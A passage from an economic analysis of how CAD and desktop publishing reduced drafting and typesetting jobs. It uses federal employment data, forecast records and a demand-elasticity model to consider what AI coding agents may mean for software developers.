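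Offshoring is the hardest cause to measure. In its forecast for 2006 to 2016, the Bureau expected offshoring to slow the growth of drafting jobs because firms could send CAD files over the internet, but it didn't estimate how many jobs would be affected. The jobs that went abroad are partly an effect of CAD, because digital files made it practical to hire drafters in other countries. Firms could post paper drawings abroad, but each round of corrections would have taken days.

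The largest lasting cause of the decline in drafting jobs is probably that engineers now draw for themselves, though the evidence is mostly the judgment of people who watched it happen. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that firms would have less reason to delegate drafting to specialists as terminals spread and became easier to use. In the 2006 Handbook the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected other technical staff to do simple drafting tasks, and it now writes that CAD and BIM let engineers and architects perform many tasks that drafters used to do. The headcounts are consistent with this, but they can't separate jobs that went to engineers from jobs that went abroad, because both reduce the American total.

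### Pay

Employment of drafters fell by 29 percent between 2006 and 2025, but their pay hardly changed after inflation. The Bureau published median pay for the main specialties in both years. The figures in the middle column adjust for the rise in consumer prices over that period, which was about 59 percent.

| Specialty | May 2006 | May 2006, in 2025 dollars | May 2025 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
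| Architectural and civil | $41,960 | $66,600 | $66,150 | –1% |
| Mechanical | $43,700 | $69,400 | $71,550 | +3% |
| Electrical and electronics | $46,830 | $74,300 | $76,870 | +3% |

Median pay did slightly better in the specialties that lost nearly half their jobs than in the one that lost a tenth. Perhaps the remaining mechanical drafters had rarer skills, or perhaps employers cut junior and lower-paid drafters first, which would raise the median even if nobody's pay rose. The medians can't distinguish these explanations, and the differences are small enough that changes in the survey could account for them.

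The gap between well-paid and badly paid drafters didn't widen from 2006 to 2025. In 2006, drafters at the ninetieth percentile of their specialty earned 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as those at the tenth, depending on the specialty. In 2025 the ratio for all drafters together was 2.2 ($102,590 to $46,700). If CAD had divided drafters into a few highly paid model builders and many low-paid operators, the gap should have grown.

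Drafters earned a median wage of $68,090 in 2025, a third more than the median American worker, and usually had a two-year degree or less. Mechanical engineers earned $104,110, 45 percent more than mechanical drafters. Architects earned $99,280, 50 percent more than architectural and civil drafters.

The comparison is seriously limited because it starts when nearly all drafters already used CAD. It shows what happened to pay as the software improved and engineers took over more of the drawing, but not what happened when drafters first switched from drawing boards to CAD, which is closer to programmers' situation now.

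### New titles for old jobs

CAD produced new job titles sooner than it produced new occupations. In its case studies, the Office of Technology Assessment found that one research center created the post of "CAD/CAM operator" (CAM is computer-aided manufacturing) in the early 1980s and hired technicians to run its CAD system. The center had been considering outside contractors for the drafting, so CAD brought work in-house and created jobs there. Elsewhere, new service firms rented out CAD equipment and technical help to companies that couldn't afford their own. The agency thought these firms might reduce the total demand for drafters by doing the work more efficiently.

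Employers mostly filled the CAD jobs by training the drafters they had. The agency gave this as one reason it expected demand for drafters to last for quite some time. The 2006 Handbook still used "CADD operator" (for computer-aided design and drafting) as another name for a drafter, so in that sense "CAD technician" was never a separate job for drafters to move into.

Some drafters moved up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in that Handbook that drafters were beginning to do work traditionally done by engineers and architects, which it counted as a source of new demand. At the same time, engineers were taking over simple drawings. A drafter could become a senior drafter, designer or supervisor, but becoming an engineer still took a college degree. Moving to a related job brought little extra pay. Civil engineering technicians, who help engineers plan and design roads and other infrastructure,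 earned a median of $64,950 in 2025, slightly less than architectural and civil drafters.

Building information modeling (BIM) has produced the clearest new specialty. Building firms employ BIM technicians and coordinators to keep the shared model consistent and find conflicts, such as a pipe running through a beam. Federal statistics don't count these workers separately, so the official figures don't show how many there are. But construction companies employed about 9,000 more drafters in 2025 than in 2018, while drafting jobs elsewhere fell by about 29,000. Construction also had the highest median pay for drafters of the main industries, at $70,640. BIM may well explain the added jobs, since contractors can use the models to plan work on site. If so, the new work replaced about a third of the jobs lost in other industries.

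### Forecasts and outcomes

Government economists have been forecasting drafting jobs since before CAD spread, and their record is useful because most of them knew about the technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The National Industry-Occupation Employment Matrix, 1970, 1978, and Projected 1990* (1981) describes the method they used around 1980. Analysts estimated each occupation's share of each industry's workers, extended the trend in that share unless they found a reason to change it, and multiplied the projected share by the industry's expected employment.

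Without adjustment, a projection that assumes a fixed ratio of engineers to drafters has both occupations growing at the same rate. Carey (1981), in *Occupational employment growth through 1990*, projected between 433,000 and 553,000 more engineers from 1978 to 1990. At the old ratio of four engineers to one drafter, that would have meant roughly 110,000 to 140,000 more drafters. The number of drafters actually grew by about 19,000 from 1979 to 1990.

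By 1983, Silvestri and colleagues at the Bureau expected CAD to "severely limit" the growth of drafting. They projected 49 percent more engineers and 40 percent more architects between 1982 and 1995, but only 5 percent more drafters, with a range of 309,000 to 327,000 jobs. Drafting grew faster than that at first, reaching 326,000 jobs by 1990, near the top of the range projected for 1995. Drawing a straight line from there to the 2006 figure gives about 303,000 jobs in 1995, just below the bottom of the range. If that is near the truth, the forecast was good for 1995 but did not predict the rise and fall in between.

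The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that CAD would reduce demand for drafters unless design activity grew substantially. That describes the years since fairly well, because growth in design work at first outweighed CAD's effect on demand and later did not. But the forecast gave no numbers or dates, which made it easier to get right. In 1986, the economists Leontief and Duchin studied the whole economy and concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. National unemployment was low in 2000, but a single occupation can lose much of its work without noticeably changing the national rate.

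The Bureau's forecasts became worse after 2006, when CAD was familiar to everyone.

| Period | Jobs at the start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2016 | 253,000 | 268,000 (+6%) | 207,700 (–18%) |
| 2008–2018 | 251,900 | about 262,000 (+4%) | 199,900 (–21%) |
| 2016–2026 | 207,700 | 222,200 (+7%) | 180,200 in 2025 (–13%) |

Much of the error in the first two forecasts came from the building slump, and the Bureau doesn't try to predict recessions. But the forecast made from 2016 was also wrong, and the slump was over by then. The Bureau based that forecast on growth in engineering services and construction, while warning that CAD and BIM let engineers and architects do drafters' tasks. Its economists identified this effect but gave it too little weight. Forecasts that start from an industry's growth tend to make this mistake when the industry is coming to rely less on one of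 its occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently forecasts 181,400 drafters in 2035, an increase of 1 percent. It expects a gain of 5,400 architectural and civil drafters to outweigh losses in every other specialty. It also expects about 14,400 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation, so employers would go on hiring beginners even if the occupation shrank. If this forecast is as far off as the last three were, the country will have about 140,000 drafters in 2035.

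## What happened to typesetters, and the jobs that followed

Drafters still hold about 180,000 jobs in the United States, but the government no longer counts typesetters as a separate occupation. There were about 193,000 typesetters in 1960 and about 72,000 in 1990, the last year the census listed them separately. Desktop publishing created a new occupation, desktop publisher, which employed 34,280 people in 2002 and employs only a few thousand now. People still choose typefaces and arrange pages, but most of them do it as one part of another job.

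### Tape, film and the end of metal type

A linotype operator typed a line and cast it at the same machine, so the machine could go no faster than its operator. Teletypesetting separated the typing from the casting. In the system described by Cockburn (1983), a sociologist who studied compositors in London, the operator usually worked at an ordinary typewriter keyboard and produced a punched paper tape. The tape could drive a casting machine in the next room or in another town, that day or a year later, and several keyboards could feed one caster to keep it busy. Operators still had to decide where each line ended, whether to hyphenate the last word, and how to space the line to fill the column.

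Computers later took over deciding where lines ended, and film replaced metal type. According to Vault, punched-paper or magnetic tape carried instructions for which letters the phototypesetting machine should project and where. The machine exposed film or photographic paper one letter at a time. Workers developed it, cut it into columns, and pasted the columns onto a board with the headlines and pictures. A camera then copied the board to make the printing plate. Nobody had to melt lead or lock pages into forms any more, but workers still had to type the copy and paste up the pages.

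The change was slow, partly because union contracts governed it. The New York local of the typographers' union agreed to teletypesetting only in 1964, and The New York Times set pages in metal until 1978.

### Typesetters in the census

The figures below up to the first one for 1970 come from the Census Bureau's historical series, which also covers drafters. The second 1970 figure and the 1980 figure come from the bureau's *Detailed Occupation of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force by Sex* (1984), and the last figure comes from its *Detailed Occupation and Other Characteristics From the EEO File* (1992).

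| Year | Typesetters and compositors | Women's share | Occupational list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 184,000 | – | Before 1960 |
| 1940 | 181,000 | – | Before 1960 |
| 1950 | 182,000 | – | Before 1960 |
| 1960 | 193,000 | – | 1970 (183,000 on the 1960 list) |
| 1970 | 163,000 | – | 1970 |
| 1970, recoded | 86,571 | 17% | 1980 |
| 1980 | 70,515 | 56% | 1980 |
| 1990 | 72,353 | 70% | 1990 |

The number of typesetters hardly changed for thirty years, then fell by 16 percent in the 1960s. Printing was not shrinking, since the number of pressmen and plate printers, who ran the presses, rose from 85,000 to 160,000 over the same decade.

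The two figures for 1970 differ by 76,000 because the government redefined the occupation. To compare 1970 with 1980, Census Bureau staff assigned the job descriptions of about 120,000 workers from the 1970 census to 1980 categories and used the results to adjust the national totals. A sample of that size would have contained only about 250 of the 163,000 compositors, and perhaps twenty-odd women who still counted as typesetters under the new definition. The recoded 1970 figures are therefore rough, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the main result, a rise in women's share from 17 to 56 percent in ten years.

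The total doesn't show how much the workforce changed. The number of male typesetters fell from 72,040 in 1970 to 31,205 in 1980 and 21,641 in 1990, while the number of women rose from 14,531 to 39,310 and then 50,712. The new keyboards probably explain much of this. The linotype's keys were laid out differently from a typewriter's, and few people outside the trade could use them. Once typesetting began at a typewriter keyboard, employers could hire anyone who typed. In Australia, the newspaper *The Age* also hired a significant number of women after it adopted new typesetting technology in the 1980s, particularly in its classified-advertising room, according to Melbourne's Old Treasury Building, a museum.

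Typesetters also became scarcer relative to press operators. There was one typesetter for every 2.8 press operators in 1970 (using the 1980 definitions), one for every 4.2 in 1980, and one for every 5 in 1990. These ratios suggest that each typesetter was producing far more type, and that growth in printing hid part of automation's effect on jobs.

It also helps explain why the total rose slightly in the 1980s, when desktop publishing was already on sale. The number of press operators grew by a fifth in that decade, and in 1990 the first page-layout programs were only about five years old. The 1990 census showed no effect of personal computers on typesetters.

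### The end of the revision loop

Phototypesetting sped up the typesetter's work without changing who did it. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes the process used until the 1980s. A designer drew a page and sent the drawing to typesetters and compositors, who produced a pasted-up page. The designer marked revisions on it and sent it back, and the typesetters redid it.

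Suppose a magazine headline ran to three lines when the designer had allowed for two. The designer could shorten it, choose smaller type or crop the picture underneath, but could not see how any of these would look until a typesetter had made the change. If each round took a day, trying all three took three days, even though the typesetter spent only a few minutes on each. With page-layout software on a personal computer, the designer could try all three in one morning.

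Most of the three days was spent waiting, so a designer who made the change personally saved nearly all of that time, even without being as skilled or as quick as a typesetter. Designers with a cheap, fairly crude tool could therefore take work away from skilled people with much better equipment. Bessen concludes that designers using computers substituted for typesetters, and that employers came to need fewer typesetters and more graphic designers.

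Drafting changed in a similar way when engineers began to model parts in three dimensions and no longer needed someone to draw them. But engineers usually cared more about the object than about the look of the drawing, while designers cared about exactly what the typesetter produced, so designers had a stronger incentive to take the work over. A product manager who can describe a software change to a coding agent and see the result a few minutes later has much the same incentive to skip the developer.

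Bessen finds signs of this kind of substitution across the economy. In American data from 1980 to 2013, average computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth about 1.7 percent a year faster. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers more. With both effects included, the gain was about 0.45 percent a year. These are correlations, and an occupation may adopt computers because it is already growing. Still, they fit the case of the typesetters, whose jobs were threatened by other workers' use of computers.

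Bessen also distinguishes partial automation, in which machines take over some of an occupation's tasks, from complete automation, in which nobody is left doing the job. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. Typesetting was never completely automated in his sense, because someone still has to decide how a page looks and notice when a column is one line too long. An occupation can apparently vanish from the statistics while people in neighboring occupations do its work with the help of machines.

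### Desktop publishers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* defines the desktop publisher's job as using software to format text and graphics for publication. Compositors had done similar work, and employers sometimes still called desktop publishers "compositors" or "typographers."

The table compares that survey with four Bureau of Labor Statistics sources: *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004*; *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*; a release for May 2020; and the current Handbook page, *Desktop Publishers*. The last column adjusts for consumer price inflation.

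| Date | Desktop publishers | Median hourly pay | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,280 | $15.20 | about $27 |
| November 2004 | 30,340 | $15.64 | about $26 |
| May 2005 | 29,910 | $15.77 | about $26 |
| May 2020 | 7,090 | $22.86 | about $29 |
| 2025 | 4,600 | $26.58 | about $27 |

The first four headcounts exclude the self-employed, but the last includes them. A fifth of today's desktop publishers work for themselves, so the number of employees in 2025 was probably about 3,700, 89 percent lower than in 2002.

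The median desktop publisher earned $55,290 in 2025, about the same as in 2002 after inflation and 8 percent more than the median for all American workers. Drafters' pay also held up while their numbers fell. In both occupations, the pay of the workers who remained did not show how many jobs were being lost.

Typesetters' pay is harder to trace, because these census tables give headcounts without wages. Employers in the 1970s generally paid women less than men, so typesetters' typical pay probably fell relative to other skilled trades as women took more of the jobs, but this is a guess based on who held them. The only direct trace of the older trade is in how desktop publishers' pay varied by employer. In May 2004 the median desktop publisher earned $36,040 in printing firms, where much of the old craft workforce had been, 24 percent more than the $29,040 median at newspaper, magazine, book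 and directory publishers.

The numbers may have fallen because people took over the layout themselves, or because there was less printing to lay out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives both reasons, noting that graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly do desktop publishers' tasks and that organizations now publish electronically what they used to print.

Printing industry employment allows a rough test of how much the decline of print explains the loss of desktop publishing jobs. The industry employed 9,060 desktop publishers in 2002 and 910 in 2020. The 910 were 0.23 percent of its workforce, which implies about 400,000 printing workers in all. Joe Webb, an industry analyst writing for the printing trade site WhatTheyThink, puts the peak of commercial printing employment at almost 830,000 in mid-1998. So printing lost roughly half its workers over 22 years and 90 percent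 of its desktop publishers over 18. If desktop publishers had declined only in line with the industry, printers would still have employed at least 4,000 in 2020. The decline of print therefore accounts for little more than half of the desktop publishing jobs lost in printing, and probably less, since the industry had already started to shrink by 2002.

### The forecast of growth

In the middle of this decline, the Bureau forecast that desktop publishing jobs would grow faster than the average for all occupations through 2014. The forecast comes from the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* for 2006–07, as reprinted in *Desktop Publishers* on the education site Edinformatics, which gives about 34,000 jobs in 2004, including the self-employed. In its earlier forecasts for 1988 to 2000, the Bureau had used "faster than the average" for growth of 20 to 30 percent. If the phrase still meant about the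 same, the Bureau expected 41,000 to 44,000 desktop publishers by 2014.

The reasoning was sensible but incomplete. Desktop publishing was replacing compositors and typesetters, and the software was getting cheaper and easier to use. Companies found it more profitable to produce newsletters and reports themselves than to send them to trade shops, so they would hire people to do it. Commercial printers could also win new customers who needed a job done quickly.

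Employer surveys suggest that companies did bring some of this work in-house for a while. Outside printing and publishing, the number of desktop publishers rose from 10,920 in 2002 to 11,780 in late 2004, though the rise is small enough to be sampling error. Over the same period, publishers cut 3,100 desktop publishers and printers cut 1,700. By 2020 most of the in-house jobs had gone too, leaving about 4,000 outside the two industries.

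The forecasters overlooked evidence in their own text. The same edition of the Handbook observed that better software let customers do much more of their own typesetting, and that competition for jobs might increase as more people learned to use it. The Handbook treated cheap, easy software as a reason for companies to employ desktop publishers, but it was an equally good reason for them to have their marketing staff do the layout instead. The Bureau made a similar mistake about drafters: it noticed that engineers were doing the drawing but still forecast growth.

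Within a few years the Bureau of Labor Statistics reversed itself, and a later edition of its *Desktop Publishers* projected a 15 percent decline from 2010 to 2020. That was also far too optimistic. If the number fell at a steady rate between 2005 and 2020, there were about 22,000 desktop publishers in 2010, and two-thirds of those jobs were gone by 2020. The current edition projects a further 14 percent decline by 2035, to 4,000 jobs, with about 300 openings a year as people retire or change occupation.

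Misses on this scale are not rare for small occupations and long horizons. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2003) checked its forecasts for 1988 to 2000, it found that 87 of 338 occupations had grown or shrunk by about as much as predicted, and another 100 were one category off on a six-step scale. The other 151, or 45 percent, were off by more. Desktop publishers went from the second-highest category to the lowest. That forecast is still relevant because forecasters now predict how many people will supervise AI agents, which is also a job operating a new tool.

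### Where the design jobs came from

Bessen's account implies that the missing typesetting jobs reappeared, at least partly, as design jobs. Webb counts about 56,000 people in American graphic design in 1987 (52,000 employees of design firms and 4,000 freelancers). Some twenty years later there were 163,000 (73,000 employees and 90,000 freelancers). These figures leave out designers who worked directly for publishers, manufacturers and other companies. They also exaggerate the growth, because graphic design had no industry code of its own in 1987 and many of the people doing it called themselves illustrators.

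Page composition could account for at most about two-thirds of the 107,000 increase in design jobs, even if all 72,353 typesetting jobs that existed in 1990 had gone and designers had taken over the work hour for hour. But some of the work went to desktop publishers, who numbered 34,280 in 2002. Subtracting them leaves work for about 38,000 designers, roughly a third of the growth.

Even a third is probably too high. By then customers sent their text on a disk or over the internet, so designers did not take over the typesetter's typing. Software also made each page quicker to compose, and office staff did some of the composing. If a designer needed half as many hours per page as a typesetter had, the share falls below a fifth.

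That leaves most of the growth to explain, and the web certainly accounts for some of it. By the 2006–07 Handbook, even desktop publishers were expected to know HTML, the code that formats web pages, because most printed material was also going online. But for the first decade after desktop publishing arrived, the growth was mostly in print. Commercial printing added more than 200,000 jobs between 1987 and 1998, and employment in book, magazine and miscellaneous publishing rose from 176,000 to 300,000 over the two decades. Webb attributes part of this to desktop publishing, which made it cheaper to prepare material for printing. Printing declined after 1998, so new design work after that is more likely to have been for screens. Without a yearly count of designers, nobody can divide the growth between the two periods.

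A third possibility is that the number of designers would have grown anyway. The Census Bureau counted 69,000 designers of all kinds in 1960, from fashion to industrial design, and 112,000 in 1970, a 62 percent rise while typesetters still set every page in metal or film. At that pace, the 56,000 graphic designers of 1987 would have grown to about 148,000 in twenty years, not far short of the 163,000 that Webb reports. The 1960s were a boom decade and the census category was much broader, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it makes it hard to argue that the new design jobs were mainly the old typesetting jobs renamed.

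Webb himself points to a different match, which he calls curious. Printing lost 230,000 workers and publishing, design and advertising gained about 250,000, but the loss took ten years and the gain took twenty. Over those twenty years, printing employment rose and fell, ending about where it had started.

### Where the typesetters went

The evidence on individual typesetters is indirect, and it differs for the men who had served apprenticeships and the women who came after them.

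Many of the men retired, and because of automation nobody replaced them. If the 72,040 male typesetters of 1970 had been spread evenly over a 45-year working life, about 32,000 would have reached retirement by 1990 and 40,000 would have remained. The actual number in 1990 was 21,641, including any who had joined since 1970, so on that assumption 18,000 or more left the trade early. The number who left early may be lower, because the trade was probably aging. The census counted 16,000 apprentices in all the printing trades in 1950 and 12,000 in 1960, so fewer young men were coming in before the first computers arrived.

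The women who had joined in the 1970s and 1980s were in a worse position, since many must have been decades from retirement. There were 50,712 of them in 1990, and their jobs disappeared over the next few years. Employment in prepress trade shops, the specialist firms that set type and made plates for printers, fell from 70,000 in 1987 to 25,000 about twenty years later, according to Webb. Webb adds that most of the people still there hardly knew what typography used to involve.

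Some typesetters became desktop publishers, and others stayed on as prepress technicians, which the Handbook continued to cover as a separate occupation. Even if every desktop publisher in 2002 had once been a typesetter, the new occupation would have absorbed fewer than half of the typesetters of 1990. The actual share must have been much smaller, because most people qualified for the job by taking classes or a certificate course, typically about a year long, and employers preferred those graduates to other beginners.

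Graphic design had more openings, but few typesetters could have taken them without going back to school. The Handbook described moving from desktop publishing into design as an option for people with artistic talent and further education, and a new graphic designer today usually needs a bachelor's degree. Schieferdecker, who cites typesetters as a precedent for software engineers, is right that the work shifted toward design, but most of the people who did the design work had not been typesetters.

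## Does cheaper work create enough new demand to keep the jobs?

Designers and office workers took over much of the typesetters' work. Each typesetter could also set more type in a day, so the same number could stay employed only if customers ordered more type. Bessen's forecast for software developers likewise depends on how much faster they work compared with how much more software customers want.

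### The condition for keeping the jobs

The number of jobs in an occupation equals its total output divided by the output of each worker. If a new tool multiplies each worker's output by A and total output grows by a factor of Q, the number of jobs changes by a factor of Q/A. For example, if a tool doubles what each programmer can produce, total output also has to double to keep the same number of jobs. If total output grows by only 50%, a quarter of the jobs are lost.

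Cheaper work can raise output by lowering the price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018) starts with the simplest case, in which wages are the only cost of making cloth and competing mills sell it at cost. If productivity rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent, sales rise by a percentage equal to the elasticity, and jobs change by that percentage minus 1. Jobs therefore grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

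In nineteenth-century American cotton mills, labor productivity rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the country needed more than three times as much labor to make it.

### How much of the product's cost is the automated work?

Most products cost more than the wages of one occupation. When drafters work twice as fast, nobody gets a building at half price, because most of the money goes to steel, land and construction crews. Let s be the occupation's share of the product's total cost, and e the elasticity. If the other costs stay the same and the seller passes on the whole saving, then, relative to the starting point:

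- cost of one unit = (1 − s) + s/A
- output = 1 / (cost of one unit)^e
- jobs = output / A

Whether cheaper work creates enough demand to keep the jobs depends partly on the work's share of the final product's cost. The two examples here assume that a tool doubles productivity and that the price elasticity of demand for the final product is 2. If drafting is 5 percent of the cost of a building, the building's cost falls by 2.5 percent and clients order 5.2 percent more. Each building needs half as much drafting, so drafting jobs fall by 47 percent. If programming is 60 percent of the cost of a software product, the product's cost falls by 30 percent, output slightly more than doubles, and programming jobs rise by 2 percent.

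Both shares are assumptions, but figures on pay and employment give rough limits for the two older occupations. There were about four engineers for each drafter until the early 1980s, and engineers now earn about 45 percent more than drafters. On those numbers, drafters received about 15 percent of the two groups' combined pay. Their share of the cost of the finished building or machine must have been far smaller. The census counted 182,000 typesetters in 1950, when printing and publishing had roughly 725,000 jobs. Typesetters therefore held at most a quarter of those jobs, and printers also had to pay for paper and presses.

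| Work and product | Cost share | Productivity | Unit cost | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting in a building | 5% (assumed) | ×2 | 0.975 | +5% | –47% |
| Drafting in engineering design | 15% (from pay and headcounts) | ×2 | 0.925 | +17% | –42% |
| Typesetting in printing | 25% (rough upper limit) | ×2 | 0.875 | +31% | –35% |
| Programming in software | 60% (assumed) | ×1.5 | 0.80 | +56% | +4% |
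| Programming in software | 60% (assumed) | ×2 | 0.70 | +104% | +2% |
| Programming in software | 60% (assumed) | ×10 | 0.46 | +373% | –53% |

Even with the most generous shares for both trades, the formula gives large job losses. It counts only the extra demand that a lower price brings. The numbers of drafters and typesetters held up for as long as they did because demand grew for other reasons, such as more engineering work and more printing.

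The result for programming is less secure. With an elasticity of 2 and doubled productivity, jobs grow only if programming makes up more than 59 percent of the cost, so the 60 percent in the example is barely enough. If the seller kept half the saving, output would rise by 38 percent and jobs would fall by 31 percent.

The last three rows also show jobs rising and then falling, although customers respond to price in the same way throughout. As programming gets cheaper, it becomes a smaller part of the cost, so each further improvement lowers the price by less. With these numbers, programming jobs peak when productivity has risen by 50 percent, also the gain Bessen had in mind for AI, and return to their starting level when it has risen by 125 percent. If machines did 90 percent of the job, each worker would be ten times as productive, and more than half of the jobs would disappear. Keeping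 all the jobs after a tenfold gain would take an elasticity of about 3.

According to Bessen, the number of weavers rose in the nineteenth century despite a much larger productivity gain, as machines eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth. But this took most of a century, while the population and its income were growing.

So far the calculation treats programming as a separate job, as drafting was, but most developers also design, test and talk to customers. Suppose developers' pay is 60 percent of a product's cost, they spend half their time coding, and a tool doubles the speed of the coding alone. The product's cost falls by 15 percent and output rises by 38 percent. Coding hours fall by 31 percent, but hours of other work rise by 38 percent, so total developer hours rise by 4 percent. Growth in other work could not have made up for drafters' lost hours in this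 way, because that work belonged to the engineers.

The table also assumes that a product always needs the same mix of work, so firms can't respond to cheaper drafting by using more of it and less of something else. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, *r*, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two kinds of work when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For each 1 percent rise in productivity, jobs then change by about (1 − s)r + se − 1 percent. When s is 5 percent, the result depends almost entirely on *r* and very little on the demand for buildings. Drafters could have gained jobs if firms had moved work to them from engineers as drawing became cheaper. Some firms did, but CAD also made engineers faster at drawing, and most of the work that moved went from drafters to engineers.

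### Why demand stops responding

The elasticity of 2 in the example is about what Bessen estimates for cotton cloth in 1810. Elasticities do not stay that high:

| Product | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value each one differently. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes and much less for curtains. When cloth is expensive, most possible uses are worth less than the price, so a price cut brings in many new ones. Once cloth is cheap, people already have nearly everything they want to make from it, so further productivity gains barely raise sales and jobs disappear. American mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in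 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss.

The model fits two centuries of data closely, but Bessen fitted it after the whole rise and fall had happened. It leaves out close substitutes and new products. The estimates cover cloth, steel and cars, so they can't show how far along the curve software is.

Low-value uses of software include a rota for one restaurant or a tool that predicts how much bread a bakery will sell. Suppose a baker would pay $3,000 for the prediction tool and a developer charges $10,000. The baker still won't buy if the price halves to $5,000, but will if it halves again to $2,500. If thousands of businesses are in the baker's position, demand will barely change as prices start to fall and then jump. Schieferdecker expects the practical limit on software to move in this way, from what developers can build to what is worth building. She adds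 that agents could keep adapting a program after delivery, which would make software less of a finished product and give customers a reason to keep paying for changes.

### Using the computer or competing with it

Economists have also tried to measure directly what computers did to employment. The two best-known answers appear to contradict each other.

Bessen found that average computer use was associated with job growth about 1.7 percent a year faster, or 0.45 percent after allowing for the work that computer users took from other occupations. He studied 317 occupations from 1980 to 2013 and measured how automated each one was by the share of its workers who used a computer, which averaged 42 percent. The 1.7 percent is large compared with the average occupation's growth of 1.2 percent a year, but it falls to 1.06 percent without a control for how easily firms could send the work abroad.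 Computer use in one decade predicted faster growth in the next, while fast growth did not predict later computer use. This is some evidence that computer use came before the growth, though Bessen notes that another factor could have caused the growth.

Without the control for offshoring, the 0.45 percent estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. It is also an average of gains in some occupations and losses in others. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where only 17 percent of workers used computers, computer use was associated with an employment loss of 0.43 percent a year. In the best-paid quarter, where 70 percent used them, employment grew.

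The economist Michael Webb measured each occupation's exposure to software by looking for verb-noun pairs that appeared both in the titles of software patents and in descriptions of the occupation's tasks. Occupations whose tasks matched many patents lost jobs and pay. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, repeated the test with a language model that compares whole descriptions, because matching single words can confuse a data bank with a financial bank. Using Webb's controls for industry, education and offshoring, they still found that exposure to software was associated with a 10 percent fall in employment and a 7 percent fall in wages between 1980 and 2010, though they concluded that Webb's word matching had exaggerated the losses.

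A loss of 10 percent over thirty years is about a third of a percent a year, close in size to the net gain Bessen found. The two results conflict mostly because Bessen's measure counts the people who work with computers, while Webb's counts the people whose tasks software can do. When managers began to type their own letters, word processing helped managers and hurt typists. Patents for text editing match the typist's tasks but few of the manager's.

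Using a computer did not protect workers whose main task someone else could now do with one, and Bessen's measure does not capture this. Typists used computers too, probably for more of the day than managers did, as did typesetters at their phototypesetting keyboards. Computer programmers must have had the highest computer use of any occupation in the sample, yet the government now counts far fewer of them than in 1990, though new job titles explain part of the fall.

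Software developers score high on both measures. They use AI tools more than almost anyone, and those tools do a large part of their work. Septiandri and colleagues list software engineers among the occupations that AI helps rather than replaces, but the patents they studied end in 2022, before coding agents existed. Bessen's estimates are the better guide if developers operate the agents, and Webb's are better if product managers and customers do.

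### More apps, about the same number of users

Phone apps are the easiest place to see whether cheap code leads to more software, because app stores count what people publish and download. Tilley (2026) reports in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, using figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. It then rose 30 percent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. Developers published 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) gives almost 560,000 for the first half of the year, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. The likely cause is "vibe coding," in which someone describes an app to an AI agent and publishes the result.

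The extra apps attracted few extra downloads. The number of new apps doubled while total downloads rose by 2 percent (Mendes, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, 2026). Researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania followed the new apps, and Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarizes their results. Monthly launches on the iPhone roughly doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, but the new apps' combined downloads and ratings in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The average new app therefore had about half as many users as before, or fewer, and a larger share of new apps had fewer than 100 downloads. The researchers checked whether a few hits had taken all the users and found no new hits.

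People did spend about 5 percent more on apps and games in the second quarter of 2026. Spending on apps other than games rose by 14.6 percent to $24.4 billion, while spending on games fell by 4.5 percent to $19.2 billion, as Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *App Store-Umsätze*. Most of the growth came from AI apps such as chatbots, so people were buying a new product rather than more of the old ones at a lower price.

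These figures are bad news for anyone hoping to earn a living from a phone app, but they are weaker evidence about the demand for software in general. Most phone apps were already free, so cheaper programming could not lower their price, and the time people spend on their phones limits how much they use them. An app that one family uses to share chores may be worth making even if it will never have more than five downloads. And most developers work on business systems, which app store figures don't include.

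The figures for the whole economy look better. By Bessen's numbers, American software output grew faster than output per developer from 2022 to 2025, so the condition for job growth held. But most of that period came before the surge in apps and before agents could do long tasks. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, find that purchased software's share of American business investment has kept growing, as have installations of the commercial products they tracked.

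Productivity may also be rising less than the amount of new code suggests. Malo and colleagues summarize what appears to be the same MIT and Pennsylvania research, which found that AI tools raised the number of code changes more than the number of projects and releases. In the formula, A should measure finished software per developer. If code doubles and releases rise by a fifth, A is closer to 1.2 than to 2, and both the extra demand and the threat to jobs are smaller.

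### When the customer does the programming

Malo and colleagues mainly ask whether companies will stop buying software and make their own. They cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents. The survey did not cover how much money was involved or whether the homemade tools worked, so one skipped subscription to a PDF editor counts the same as a canceled accounting system.

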